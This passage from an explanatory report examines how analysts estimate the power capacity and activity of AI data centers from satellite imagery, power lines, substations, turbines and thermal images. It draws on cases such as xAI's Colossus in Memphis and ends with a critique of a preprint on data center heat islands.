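Epoch AI's more cautious figure is that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, there would be an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, an analyst would need an estimate of 140 MW to be about 90% confident that a site exceeds 100 MW. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 1% of estimates would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

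A total for many sites can be more accurate, in percentage terms, than the estimate for any one of them. With ten sites of equal size and independent errors, the total would be within about 11% of the true value four times out of five. However, adding sites together does not reduce errors that affect every site in the same direction, such as assuming too low a cooling overhead for all ten.

### Misread and missing equipment

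The factor of 1.4 is of little use if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, and its formula gave 1.5 GW. Air-cooled condensers use outside air to turn hot refrigerant gas back into liquid, without evaporating water.

Mistaking a dry condenser for a cooling tower causes a large error because evaporation absorbs a lot of heat. A kilogram of air that warms by 10 °C in a dry condenser carries away about 10 kilojoules. If the air also picks up 10 grams of water vapor, as it might in a cooling tower, it carries away about 34 kilojoules. Applying the tower formula to a dry unit therefore gives several times the heat that its fans actually remove.

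Epoch AI recognised that 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of Fairwater's size. The same mistake at a smaller site could go unnoticed. An analyst who overestimated a 50 MW building by a factor of three would get 150 MW, which is an ordinary capacity for a new AI building.

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious outdoor fans to count. An analyst could estimate its capacity from floor area instead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* confirmed that power capacity correlates strongly with floor area, and used machine learning to estimate missing capacities from features including floor area and climate.

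Floor area is a less reliable guide to capacity when data centers differ in how densely they pack their equipment. Cleanview's figures for the first Omaha building, 87 MW in 303,126 square feet, come to about 3.1 kilowatts per square metre. The data center at Ajman has a planned capacity of 100 MW on 100,000 square metres, or 1 kilowatt per square metre, although that area may include more than the data halls. Applying one site's ratio to the other would give an estimate wrong by a factor of about three. The range will probably widen as AI racks draw more power in the same space.

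Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to classify and count both and add their estimated capacities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. With a range that wide, an analyst could distinguish Colossus from a 50 MW or 1 GW site, but not from a 450 MW one.

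Spare units are another source of error. Operators install more chillers than they need so that one can fail or be repaired without stopping the servers. If a site needs 24 chillers and has 30, adding up the capacity of all 30 overstates the need by 25%. Epoch AI's tuning probably corrects for the usual number of spares, since many of its reference values were for IT power. The estimate would still be off for a site with unusually many or few spares.

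The number of chillers in use also changes from hour to hour. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026), a simulation study, models chillers that switch on and off as the servers' load changes, and assumes that idle servers draw half their peak power. In that model, a site with 100 MW of peak IT power could draw anywhere from 50 to 100 MW with the same chillers installed.

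The Federation also points out that an image cannot show how fast a fan is spinning. Colored fringes can show that the blades are turning, but a fan at half speed moves about half as much air as one at full speed. It also needs only about an eighth of the power, so an operator has good reason to run all the fans slowly instead of half of them fast. Every fan may therefore be turning even when the load is light.

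### Heim and Pilz's objection

These results support some of the doubts Heim and Pilz raised in 2024 about judging chips and power consumption from satellite images. The Federation replies that images are still valuable for independently checking visible construction and broadly estimating capacity. Epoch AI is more optimistic, arguing that large chillers are hard to hide and that it can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications.

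Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between capacity and consumption. Epoch AI's model estimates how much power a site could use, and accuracy to within a factor of 1.4 is enough to separate small sites from large ones. Heim and Pilz wrote about consumption, which depends on the load and on fan speeds that the image does not show.

Their objection about chips is stronger. At Omaha, the estimated computing capacity of a 79 MW building varies by a factor of ten depending on the assumed chip type. Ownership records can narrow that range for Google or Microsoft, but they would help much less with an owner who bought chips secretly. Such an owner would not publish permits either. An inspector could still set an upper limit on the site's computing capacity by assuming it held the most efficient chips on the market.

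### Warm-water liquid cooling

The cooling model assumes a stable relationship between fans and megawatts, which warmer coolant changes. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less energy for cooling than air cooling. Coolant is typically about 30 °C today. To work without chillers in every climate zone, cooling towers need coolant at 33 °C and dry coolers need it at 49 °C, so many liquid-cooled sites will still use chillers for part of the year. Frore Systems, a maker of cooling equipment, claims that its product can run with coolant at 53 °C, which would make dry coolers sufficient in all the climate zones that Zhang and colleagues modelled.

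An analyst who can tell dry coolers from chillers may still misjudge the capacity of the dry coolers, which depends on how much warmer the coolant is than the air. On a 25 °C day, a dry cooler would release about twice as much heat from water that returns from the racks at 55 °C (30 degrees warmer than the air) as from water that returns at 40 °C (15 degrees warmer). The cooler would look the same from above in both cases. If the analyst does not know the coolant temperature, counting fans is a less reliable way to estimate power for dry coolers than for chillers.

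Cooling towers look the same whether or not there are chillers indoors, but chillers add compressor heat that the towers must also remove. Seven towers like those at Omaha have a nominal capacity of 106 MW, which supports about 79 MW of IT power at a cooling overhead of 1.33. If the overhead fell to 1.07 without chillers, the same towers could support about 99 MW, so an analyst who still assumed 1.33 would miss the 25% increase in IT power.

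The peak PUE also needs adjusting. Epoch AI's default of 1.2 is already high for the best liquid-cooled sites, and Zhang and colleagues expect emerging designs to reach an annual PUE of 1.03 to 1.04, though the peak on a hot afternoon may be somewhat higher. Warmer coolant makes servers draw more power, so the coolant temperature with the lowest PUE does not always give the lowest total energy use.

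Some sites will probably have both dry coolers and chillers. Dry coolers that are sufficient for 99.5% of the year still fall short for about 44 hours, and an operator who cannot reduce the load on the hottest afternoons may install chillers for those hours. Adding the capacity of these backup chillers to that of the dry coolers would count the same heat twice. Other chillers may cool the air in the halls all year, and the analyst should add their capacity. An overhead image does not show how the machines are connected, so the analyst needs a permit or an engineering drawing to tell the two arrangements apart.

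## Checking the estimate against power lines, substations and generators

The electricity that a data center turns into heat is supplied through lines, transformers or generators, all of which have limited capacity. An analyst can use those limits to check an estimate based on cooling equipment. The two methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason, since a wrong guess about coolant temperature doesn't affect a count of transformers.

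### How much a line can carry

A transmission line normally carries three-phase power, meaning alternating current on three sets of wires. Its capacity depends on the voltage and on how much current the wires can take before they overheat and sag:

Power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The power factor allows for current that delivers no useful power, and 0.95 is a reasonable value for a data center. A thick overhead wire can carry roughly 1,000 amperes in warm weather. At 161 kilovolts (kV), the voltage of a line that serves Colossus in Memphis, the limit is:

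1.732 × 161,000 V × 1,000 A × 0.95 = 265 MW

The same calculation gives approximate limits for other common voltages. Lines at 345 kV and above usually have several wires for each phase.

| Voltage | Wires per phase (assumed) | Approximate limit of one circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 69 kV | 1 | 114 MW |
| 138 kV | 1 | 227 MW |
| 161 kV | 1 | 265 MW |
| 230 kV | 1 | 378 MW |
| 345 kV | 2 | 1,140 MW |
| 500 kV | 3 | 2,470 MW |

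These limits apply to the short lines that connect a data center to the grid. On lines hundreds of kilometres long, voltage drop and grid stability impose lower limits.

The towers help an analyst estimate a line's voltage. Air insulates the bare wires, so a higher voltage needs wider gaps, which means taller towers, longer insulators and a broader strip of cleared land. The analyst can work out a tower's height from its shadow, which is as long as the tower is tall when the sun is 45° above the horizon. A tower with six attachment points for wires usually carries two circuits, which doubles the capacity. The wires are only about 3 centimetres thick, a tenth of a pixel's width in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, so the analyst looks for the tower's arms or their shadows instead.

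Lines at 138 and 161 kV look almost the same, but confusing them changes the capacity estimate by only 17%. Mistaking a 161 kV line for a 345 kV line with paired wires would overstate the capacity about fourfold.

### Transformers and a worked example

A substation's transformers lower the voltage for the site, and their ratings often set a tighter limit than the line. The manufacturer Prolec GE lists wind-farm transformers rated up to 116 megavolt-amperes (MVA) at 138 kV and 211 MVA at 345 kV. Multiplied by the power factor, these ratings are about 110 and 200 MW. Each unit also has two lower ratings, which normally apply when some or all of its cooling fans are off.

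An analyst must check that the yard contains transformers, because it may be a switchyard rather than a substation. Switchyards route power without changing its voltage and generally have no visible transformers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Suppose a 138 kV line with two circuits leads to a substation with three of the 116 MVA transformers. The line could carry 454 MW, but the transformers limit the site to 331 MW through this connection. The owner probably wants the servers to keep running if one transformer fails. The other two could supply 220 MW, about as much as one circuit of the line. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 220 MW would support 184 MW of IT power.

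If the estimate of total facility power from the chillers outside were 131 MW, it would be compatible with the electrical estimate, and the extra electrical capacity might be for another building. If it were 400 MW, the analyst would have to look for a second substation or an on-site power plant, or check whether the cooling units were really chillers.

### The substations at Colossus

The Federation applied this reasoning to Colossus. In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked two substations on an overhead image. It listed the capacity of the existing one, northeast of the building, as 8 MW and that of a future one, to the northwest, as 150 MW. In an image from October 2025, the Federation found a third substation to the southeast. It was about the same size as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

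The inference was correct. In a public update, MLGW (2025) described a second new substation, then under construction, that would supply another 150 MW and bring the total to 300 MW. But this was an easy test, because the same utility was connecting both substations for the same customer and had published the answer five months before the date of the image. An analyst would do less well with an unfamiliar design and no known substation nearby to compare it with.

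A substation's capacity can also differ from the power it supplies. In May 2025 the northwestern substation was supplying 142 MW, apparently because xAI's total allocation was 150 MW and the old substation provided the other 8. According to MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, the old substation could reach 50 MW with several more circuit breakers. Data Center Dynamics put the cost of that upgrade at $760,000, compared with $24 million for the new substation. The old substation's size would have given an observer little reason to estimate 8 MW rather than 50 MW.

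Power lines can have spare capacity too, so a large new load does not always need a new line. By the formula above, 150 MW at 161 kV takes about 570 amperes, well within the capacity of one thick wire. MLGW still required $1.7 million of improvements to an existing 161 kV line before it could supply xAI with 150 MW. The line may have had thinner wires, or other customers may have been using part of its capacity, and neither would be obvious from above.

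A finished substation may also be idle. The second 150 MW needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis. xAI had agreed to use less grid power when demand was high.

Electricity bills are a better record of consumption. The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) reports that xAI's bills averaged $4.5 million a month in 2025 and rose in April, when the new substation appeared to be fully connected. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, $4.5 million a month would buy an average of about 100 MW from the grid.

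### Shared, buried and indoor connections

A nearby substation may serve other customers. xAI's second Memphis site, now called Colossus 2, is close to a very large substation and a TVA gas plant. In May 2025 the site was using little electricity, and MLGW was waiting for a final power request, which discussions had put at anywhere from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. An analyst who assigned the whole substation to the building would have assumed a connection that did not yet exist. Following the lines out of a substation can show whether they also lead elsewhere.

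The Federation notes that the connection between a substation and a data hall can run above or below ground, so a lack of visible cables is only weak evidence that the two are not connected. Older images may show the open trench from when a buried cable was laid.

Indoor substations, common in China and the Gulf, hide the transformers an analyst needs to count. Some buildings contain gas-insulated switchgear, which seals the live parts in gas and needs much less space than open-air equipment. Others enclose the transformers to reduce noise. The size of the building is therefore a poor guide to the substation's capacity. If the incoming line runs overhead, it can give an upper limit on that capacity, and images taken before the roof went on may show the transformers.

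### The turbines in Memphis

If a data center has its own power plant, the grid connection can hardly limit how much power it uses. At Colossus, xAI began installing gas turbines soon after announcing the project in June 2024, before the new substation was ready. From above, a turbine has a round exhaust stack and a square gray air filter. Turbines usually stand in rows, facing the same way.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, obtained photographs from a flight on 31 March 2025 that showed 35 turbines. The group's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW. With the 150 MW from the grid, the site had about 572 MW of supply. Counting only substations would have missed almost three quarters of it. But the total would have overstated the load if some turbines were spares, and the published capacity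 of Colossus was only 300 MW.

The Federation compared the 35 turbines with permits for 15 that it dates to 2024. Other records indicate that xAI had no turbine permits when the plane flew over. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* describes an August 2024 records request that found no permits and a January 2025 application for 15 turbines. The application covered the turbines xAI had asked to keep permanently, and MLGW described it as pending in May 2025.

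After the photographs came out, Memphis mayor Paul Young claimed that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The law center then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025).

At full output, 33 average turbines would generate about 398 MW. The thermal images do not show that the turbines were generating that much, because a turbine is hot at partial load and stays warm for some time after it stops. The images also cover only one flight. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the mayor's claim, because 18 of the 33 turbines would have had to be cooling down at once.

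On 17 June 2025, the law center gave notice that it intended to sue xAI on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. By then, newer satellite images showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones. The law center says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the notice. On 2 July, the county health department approved a permit for 15 turbines. The Federation counted 12 in October and concluded that xAI was complying. That count is within the permitted number, but an ordinary photograph cannot show whether the turbines' emissions met the permit's limits.

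### A power plant across the state line

The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a power plant for Colossus 2. According to Scientific American, the data center is just across the state line in Memphis, so an image of the data center alone could miss its main source of power. Noise complaints from neighbors in November 2025 were the first public sign that the turbines were running, according to the law center.

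The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes 27 turbines, with a total capacity of nearly 500 MW, still on the trailers that delivered them. Trailers can be moved between images, so a turbine count is reliable only for the day of the photograph. The news organisation Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the plant in late January 2026 and described the flight in *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. The footage showed more than a dozen unpermitted turbines in use, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Floodlight. About two weeks before the flight, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had stated that even portable turbines need permits.

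In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site. The NAACP sued in April over turbines operating there without permits, and by October the case covered 69 turbines, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). State regulators had meanwhile let some temporary units run for another five months because the permanent ones were late. On 30 October, a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile equipment and allowed the case to continue. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she had not yet ruled on a request for an injunction.

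### Backup generators and air permits

Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air permit for them. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. An image can show how many of the planned generators have arrived.

Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site at its peak. If a permit lists 50 generators of 3 MW each, the total facility power is probably around 150 MW, or somewhat less if a few are spares. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT power would be about 125 MW.

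The largest AI sites often have less backup than this, probably because a training run can be saved and restarted after a power cut, while a bank or hospital needs its servers without interruption. The operator may back up only the cooling, storage and network equipment. Batteries can also replace some generators. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* reports 150 MW of batteries at Colossus for outages and periods of high demand. Low generator capacity is therefore only weak evidence of a small load, although high capacity is good evidence of a large one.

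Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power for each building at Stargate Abilene, based on company reports, the cooling equipment, the chips, the substations and the gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest was 37% above the lowest, which is reassuring if the sources are independent, but less so if several of them came from the same design document.

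### Night-time lights and exhaust seen from space

Night-time lights add little to these estimates. The main American satellite sensor that records them has pixels about 750 metres wide, so the Abilene site would cover only about six pixels. The sensor picks up outdoor lamps, whose brightness has no fixed relationship to the power the servers draw. A newly lit patch might reveal construction at a remote site, but Sentinel-2 would show the cleared land in more detail.

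Some satellites can measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant in turbine exhaust. The law center cites a press report of a study that used NASA data and found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis. The rise is weak evidence about the turbines, because the same industrial park contains a TVA gas plant and a steel mill, and weather also changes the concentration. The measurement would be more useful in a remote area with few other sources of exhaust, but it would not help in studying a data center that took all its power from the grid.

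## Reading thermal infrared images

Chillers, substations and generators show how much power a site could use. A thermal infrared camera can help show whether the site is using that power, because equipment warms up when it runs. However, the camera records only the radiation that surfaces emit, and very little of a data center's heat leaves as radiation.

### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total over all wavelengths:

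Radiated power = ε × σ × area × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ when area is in square metres and power is in watts. The emissivity, ε, is the power the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. Paint, concrete, soil and leaves have emissivities above 0.9, while that of clean bare metal can be below 0.2.

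A satellite sensor measures radiation in one or more narrow bands, and software converts that to a temperature using an assumed emissivity. If the software assumes 0.95 for a roof whose emissivity is 0.90, a roof at 27 °C will seem about 3 °C colder than it is. Bare metal causes larger errors because it mostly reflects the sky, which is very cold in the infrared, so a shiny duct full of hot air can look colder than the roof under it.

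Sunlight heats dark roofs and tarmac to tens of degrees above the air temperature. It also reflects off surfaces in the mid-wave band, which SatVu's cameras use. A surface at 27 °C that reflects a tenth of the midday sunlight at 4 micrometres reflects roughly a third as much radiation as it emits, and may look about 7 °C too warm. The long-wave band has almost no reflected sunlight. Night images avoid the reflection, but concrete and tarmac release stored heat for hours after sunset, so the hours before dawn are best for picking out equipment that makes its own heat.

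Water vapor in the atmosphere absorbs some of the radiation on its way up and adds some of its own. Analysts correct for this with weather data. Any remaining error affects neighboring surfaces about equally, so a difference between two roofs in one image is more reliable than the temperature of either.

### Why temperature does not give megawatts

Suppose a data center has 10,000 square metres of outdoor equipment at 37 °C and its surroundings are at 27 °C. At an emissivity of 0.95, each square metre of equipment radiates about 61 watts more than a square metre of the surroundings. The whole area radiates an extra 0.6 MW, which is about half a percent of the site's heat if it draws 120 MW.

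The heat that a data center does not radiate leaves mostly as warm air or water vapor, which a thermal camera hardly records. Satellite cameras record the ground by using bands in which air is nearly transparent, and the warm air above a chiller is almost as transparent as the cooler air around it. The image shows only the solid parts that the warm air heats, such as coils, fan guards and casings.

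The temperature of those parts depends on more than the heat passing through them. If the fans move twice as much air, the air warms by half as much while carrying away the same heat. A chiller with fast fans can therefore look cooler than an identical one with slow fans and the same load. Cooling towers can be even more misleading. On a dry afternoon at 40 °C, the water in a tower might be at 25 to 30 °C, so the top of the tower could look colder than the surrounding roofs while the tower releases 100 MW of heat.

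Sunlight also delivers a lot of energy compared with the heat from the servers. The midday sun provides about 1,000 watts per square metre, so the 100,000 square metres planned at Ajman would receive about 100 MW, as much as the site's planned capacity. A new coat of white paint could change the site's daytime temperature more than a change in its computing load would.

### Mixed pixels

When a pixel is larger than the warm equipment, the satellite records an average of the equipment and everything around it. For small temperature differences, the rise in the pixel is approximately:

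Rise in pixel = (equipment area / pixel area) × rise in equipment temperature

A 100-metre pixel covers 10,000 square metres. If 400 square metres of it is equipment 10 °C warmer than the background, the pixel appears warmer by 4% of 10 °C, or 0.4 °C. If the equipment straddles the corner where four pixels meet, each may appear only 0.1 °C warmer.

Sixty-eight chillers could cool a 100 MW site. At roughly 30 square metres each, they would cover about 2,000 square metres. If they stood in a row that crossed five 100-metre pixels, each pixel would contain about 400 square metres of chillers.

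Modern sensors can register a difference of 0.4 °C, but weather, soil moisture and shadows cause differences at least as large. To reduce these effects, an analyst could compare the site with similar land nearby and average many images. Suppose the difference between the two places still varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1 °C. With 20 clear images from the year before start-up and 20 from the year after, the standard error of the change would be about 0.3 °C, so a rise of 0.4 °C could easily be due to chance.

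### Thermal satellites

NASA (2026) lists surface-temperature products from Landsat 8 and 9 and from MODIS, a sensor on two older satellites that covers nearly the whole Earth every day. The table compares these instruments with ECOSTRESS, a thermal sensor on the International Space Station, and with SatVu's satellites. The last column gives the result of the mixed-pixel formula for 400 square metres of equipment 10 °C warmer than the background.

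| Instrument | Pixel size | In orbit | Timing | Rise in pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 1 km | Since 1999 | Day and night passes | 0.004 °C |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Since 2013 and 2021 | Every 16 days for each satellite, in the morning | 0.4 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | Since 2018 | Irregular, at varying times of day | 0.8 °C |
| HotSat-1 | 3.5 m | June 2023, failed that December | No longer working | 10 °C |
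| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Since March 2026 | On order | 10 °C |

Landsat is most useful for studying a site's history. Piksel's *Surface Temperature Satellite Data*, a guide from an Indonesian government data service, recommends Landsat 5 as a baseline for the 1980s to the 2000s, so an analyst can check how warm the land was long before anyone built on it. The temperature files use a 30-metre grid, but the thermal sensor's pixels are 100 metres wide, so the images look sharper than they are.

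The space station passes over a given place at different times on different days, so ECOSTRESS can observe a site in the afternoon or at night. Its five thermal bands allow the software to estimate temperature and emissivity separately, according to the catalogue entry *ECOSTRESS Land Surface Temperature and Emissivity Daily L2 Global 70m V001*. The entry lists coverage from 52° north to 52° south, which excludes Scandinavia.

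Location errors matter more for a single building than for a field or a city. The space station's pointing information is coarse compared with an ECOSTRESS pixel, so the operators match each image to a base map and grade the result. NASA advises using only images graded "best" or "good" when location is important. An analyst who ignored the grades could mistake a neighboring building's warm roof for the data center's.

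Only the HotSat satellites have small enough pixels to separate cooling equipment from the roof beside it. But a single chiller about 2.2 metres wide fills only part of a 3.5-metre pixel, so a unit 10 °C warmer than the background might appear only about 6 °C warmer. A block of chillers side by side would appear closer to its true temperature.

ESA's *HotSat-1 Overview* describes the first satellite as a 100-kilogram pathfinder that could also record video. It worked for about six months. With HotSat-2, SatVu again depends on one satellite, and another failure would stop the service until SatVu launched a replacement. SatVu plans a larger constellation that would eventually offer 20 visits a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. That would be enough to follow a site from hour to hour when the sky is clear.

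### The Rockdale image

SatVu claimed that its December 2025 image of the bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showed "near-real-time activity" and made clear which parts of the facility were active and which were dormant.

The image was about two years old when SatVu released it. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* dates it to 2023, before HotSat-1 failed. The image still shows what the camera could detect, but it is not evidence of what the mine was doing at the time of release. SatVu did not name the facility, but journalists connected it with the mine that Riot Platforms runs in Rockdale.

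SatVu's interpretation is plausible, since loaded transformers and running coolers are warm and a 3.5-metre pixel is small enough to show them. But a unit that looks cool is not necessarily dormant, because it could be a spare or have a shiny casing or fast fans. SatVu's announcement includes no capture time, temperatures or electricity records, so readers cannot check the claim against the mine's activity.

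Rockdale would be a good place for an independent test, because bitcoin miners in Texas often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive. An evaluator could order images during normal operation and during shutdowns, and ask an analyst who had not seen the electricity records to sort them. The results would show how often the analyst was right and how much of the site had to be running for activity to be visible in the images.

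The thermal flight over xAI's turbines in Memphis supports the idea that heat can show whether equipment is running, but it was an easier test. Gas turbine exhaust can reach hundreds of degrees, while cooling equipment may be only about ten degrees warmer than its surroundings. The camera was also much closer to its target because it was on an aircraft.

### Detecting a start-up

Thomas Cobti, a vice president at SatVu, told Payload that thermal images can reveal when a data center turns on its air conditioning, when a substation begins emitting heat and when water cooling is in use. This method suits new sites because the observer can compare the same equipment before and after it starts running, without estimating its load.

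A thermal camera records only the outer surface of a building, so Cobti's remark that high-resolution thermal images show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure" is misleading if taken literally. A well-insulated roof lets through about 0.25 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. With the hall at 30 °C and the night air at 10 °C, about 5 watts per square metre would reach the roof's surface. An outdoor surface in a light breeze loses 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so the hall's heat would warm the roof by only 0.3 to 0.5 °C, and the useful evidence is in the equipment outside.

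Transformers may give better evidence than chillers, because their heat warms the tank instead of being carried off first by a fast stream of air. At full load, the oil at the top of a large transformer can be about 60 °C warmer than the air. A transformer connected to the grid without a load is still slightly warm, because its core constantly loses some power. Most of the other losses grow with the square of the current, so at half load they are a quarter of their full-load value. The oil takes hours to warm or cool, so the image reflects the load over the past few hours and an observer is less likely to miss a short pause. This advantage disappears if the transformers are indoors or also serve other customers.

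Equipment can also be warm before the servers start. Builders test a new cooling plant with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate servers. During a test, the chillers and transformers may look the same as they would with the halls full of working chips. An analyst relying on a single image taken then could date the start-up weeks or months too early.

A series of thermal images is better evidence of a start-up than a single image. The utility first connects the transformers, then the cooling plant runs on and off during tests, and finally more and more chillers stay warm as the owner fills the halls with servers. With a usable image every week, an observer could date the first sustained operation to within about a week, though a month of cloud would widen the uncertainty to a month. To confirm a start-up, the observer would also need repeated images taken at similar hours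 and in similar weather, because a warm afternoon after a cold morning could look like new activity.

### Masking heat

One argument for using thermal images to verify AI agreements is that the heat from computing is hard to mask. Energy conservation partly supports this, because an owner can store only a little of the heat, and only briefly.

A thermal camera detects temperature differences, which a data center's owner can reduce without producing less heat. With twice the airflow, the air might warm by 5 °C instead of 10 °C, and the coils and casings would be closer to the temperature of their surroundings. The owner would need more fans, which an ordinary photograph might reveal. A canopy above the equipment could also hide the warm parts while letting warm air escape from the sides.

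A data center's heat is hard to eliminate but easier to make inconspicuous. A thermal image that shows no warm equipment is strong evidence that a site is idle only if the observer knows where the heat would leave and the camera has high enough resolution to record it there.

### Steady temperatures

A steady temperature through the day is also not a reliable sign of a working data center. The argument for it is that servers run day and night, while ordinary buildings warm and cool with the sun. A busy data center's heat output may well be nearly constant, but the temperature of its outdoor equipment changes with the air temperature. A dry cooler has to be warmer than the outside air to release heat. If the air goes from 15 °C at night to 35 °C in the afternoon, a cooler that stays 10 °C warmer than the air goes from 25 to 45 °C.

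An observer should look for a steady temperature difference between the cooling equipment and the surrounding air, measured in the shade or at night. The difference should persist on cold nights, when an office building needs little cooling. It may still change if the fans speed up or the servers have less work at night. The workload of public computing services follows their users' daily habits, while a long AI training run can keep its chips busy around the clock.

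Landsat could not be used for this test because its regular daytime images of a place are all taken at about the same time in the morning. Two HotSat-2 images, one from mid-afternoon and one from before dawn, would be more informative than ten taken at 10 in the morning. They still would not be enough to identify the site as a data center, since cold stores, bitcoin mines and many factories also run all night.

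### The data heat island preprint

In *The data heat island effect*, a preprint from March 2026, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues argue that data centers warm the land around them enough for low-resolution satellites to detect the warming kilometres from the site. If this were true, a search for hidden sites could start with free temperature maps of whole countries.

They combined MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. To reduce the influence of other heat sources, they kept the 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas. Removing problematic data left 6,733 data points. After averaging temperatures by month and removing seasonal effects, they calculated the change at each site:

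Rise = temperature in a given month − average temperature over the previous k months

With a five-year baseline (k = 60), land surface temperature was 2.07 °C higher on average after a data center opened, with increases ranging from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C. The average rise was at least 1 °C up to 4.5 kilometers from the site, fell to 30% of its central value by 7 kilometers and was still measurable at 10 kilometers. Marinoni and colleagues counted about 343 million people living within 10 kilometers of the data centers.

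The researchers' working assumption was that heat from computing caused the temperature rise, and their proposed remedies included more efficient chips and algorithms. But they did not compare data centers with warehouses or other new buildings, so they cannot tell whether the servers or the construction caused the rise. Chris Preist of the University of Bristol suggested follow-up research to separate the heat produced by computing from the heat of the building, including heat from sunlight on its surfaces, according to Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*.

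### The energy check

The heat from the servers can be compared with the heat needed to produce the reported warming. Spreading 100 MW evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, or 314 square kilometres, gives about 0.3 watts per square metre. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, made a similar calculation for a radius of 1.6 kilometres, using the loss rate of 10 to 15 watts per square metre per degree. The table extends his calculation to larger circles on the impossible assumption that all the heat goes into the ground inside the circle.

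| Radius | Heat from 100 MW | Greatest possible average rise | Rise reported in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km | 12.4 W/m² | 0.8–1.2 °C | About 1.5 °C, as Masley reads the graph |
| 4.5 km | 1.6 W/m² | 0.1–0.16 °C | 1 °C at the edge |
| 10 km | 0.3 W/m² | 0.02–0.03 °C | Still measurable at the edge |

Most of the heat rises or blows away. Masley guesses that during the day 2 to 5% would reach the ground within 1.6 kilometres, warming it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. But even if all the heat stayed, 100 MW could not produce the reported rise.

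Most of the data centers in the preprint were also much smaller than 100 MW. In an analysis for the Uptime Institute, *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Judge (2026) describes them as mainly 10 to 20 MW facilities that predate the AI boom. Warming the land by 1 °C out to 4.5 kilometres would take at least 640 MW of heat, more than 40 times what a 15 MW site releases.

The Uptime Institute serves the data center industry, which has an interest in dismissing the effect, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Judge does expect waste heat to become more important as sites grow and generate their own power with gas turbines.

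### Buildings as an alternative explanation

Masley and Judge both attribute the warming mainly to new buildings and car parks. Masley assumes that these surfaces are 20 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day. Each pixel on a 500-metre grid covers 250,000 square metres, so 25,000 square metres of new construction would raise its average temperature by 2 °C, and 112,500 square metres would raise it by 9 °C, close to the largest rise in the preprint. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) puts rural land with dense vegetation 10 to 20 °C below urban surfaces, so Masley's assumption is at the high end of that range. It adds that the pattern may reverse at night.

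Other development could explain the warming farther out, because data centers often open in areas that are also gaining roads, factories and housing. The preprint cites a rise of about 2 °C in the Bajío region of Mexico, which has many data centers. Masley points out that the region received $37.6 billion in foreign investment from 2004 to 2019, nearly two-thirds of it for manufacturing. He makes the same objection about Aragón in Spain, where one solar project covers 650 hectares.

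In the article that Slashdot reposted, Marinoni said the rises in these two regions "couldn't otherwise be explained". Excluding dense cities does not answer the objection that other development could explain the rises, because factories and solar farms on former farmland are outside dense cities too. Comparing each data center with a place that had similar development but no data center would be a stronger reply.

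Masley also questions the preprint's population figure and temperature data. Adding up the residents around each site would count people more than once where data centers are close together, as in Loudoun County, Virginia. He notes that the paper the preprint cites for its temperature data describes a European product with 250-metre pixels, not a worldwide one with 500-metre pixels.

### The jump at opening

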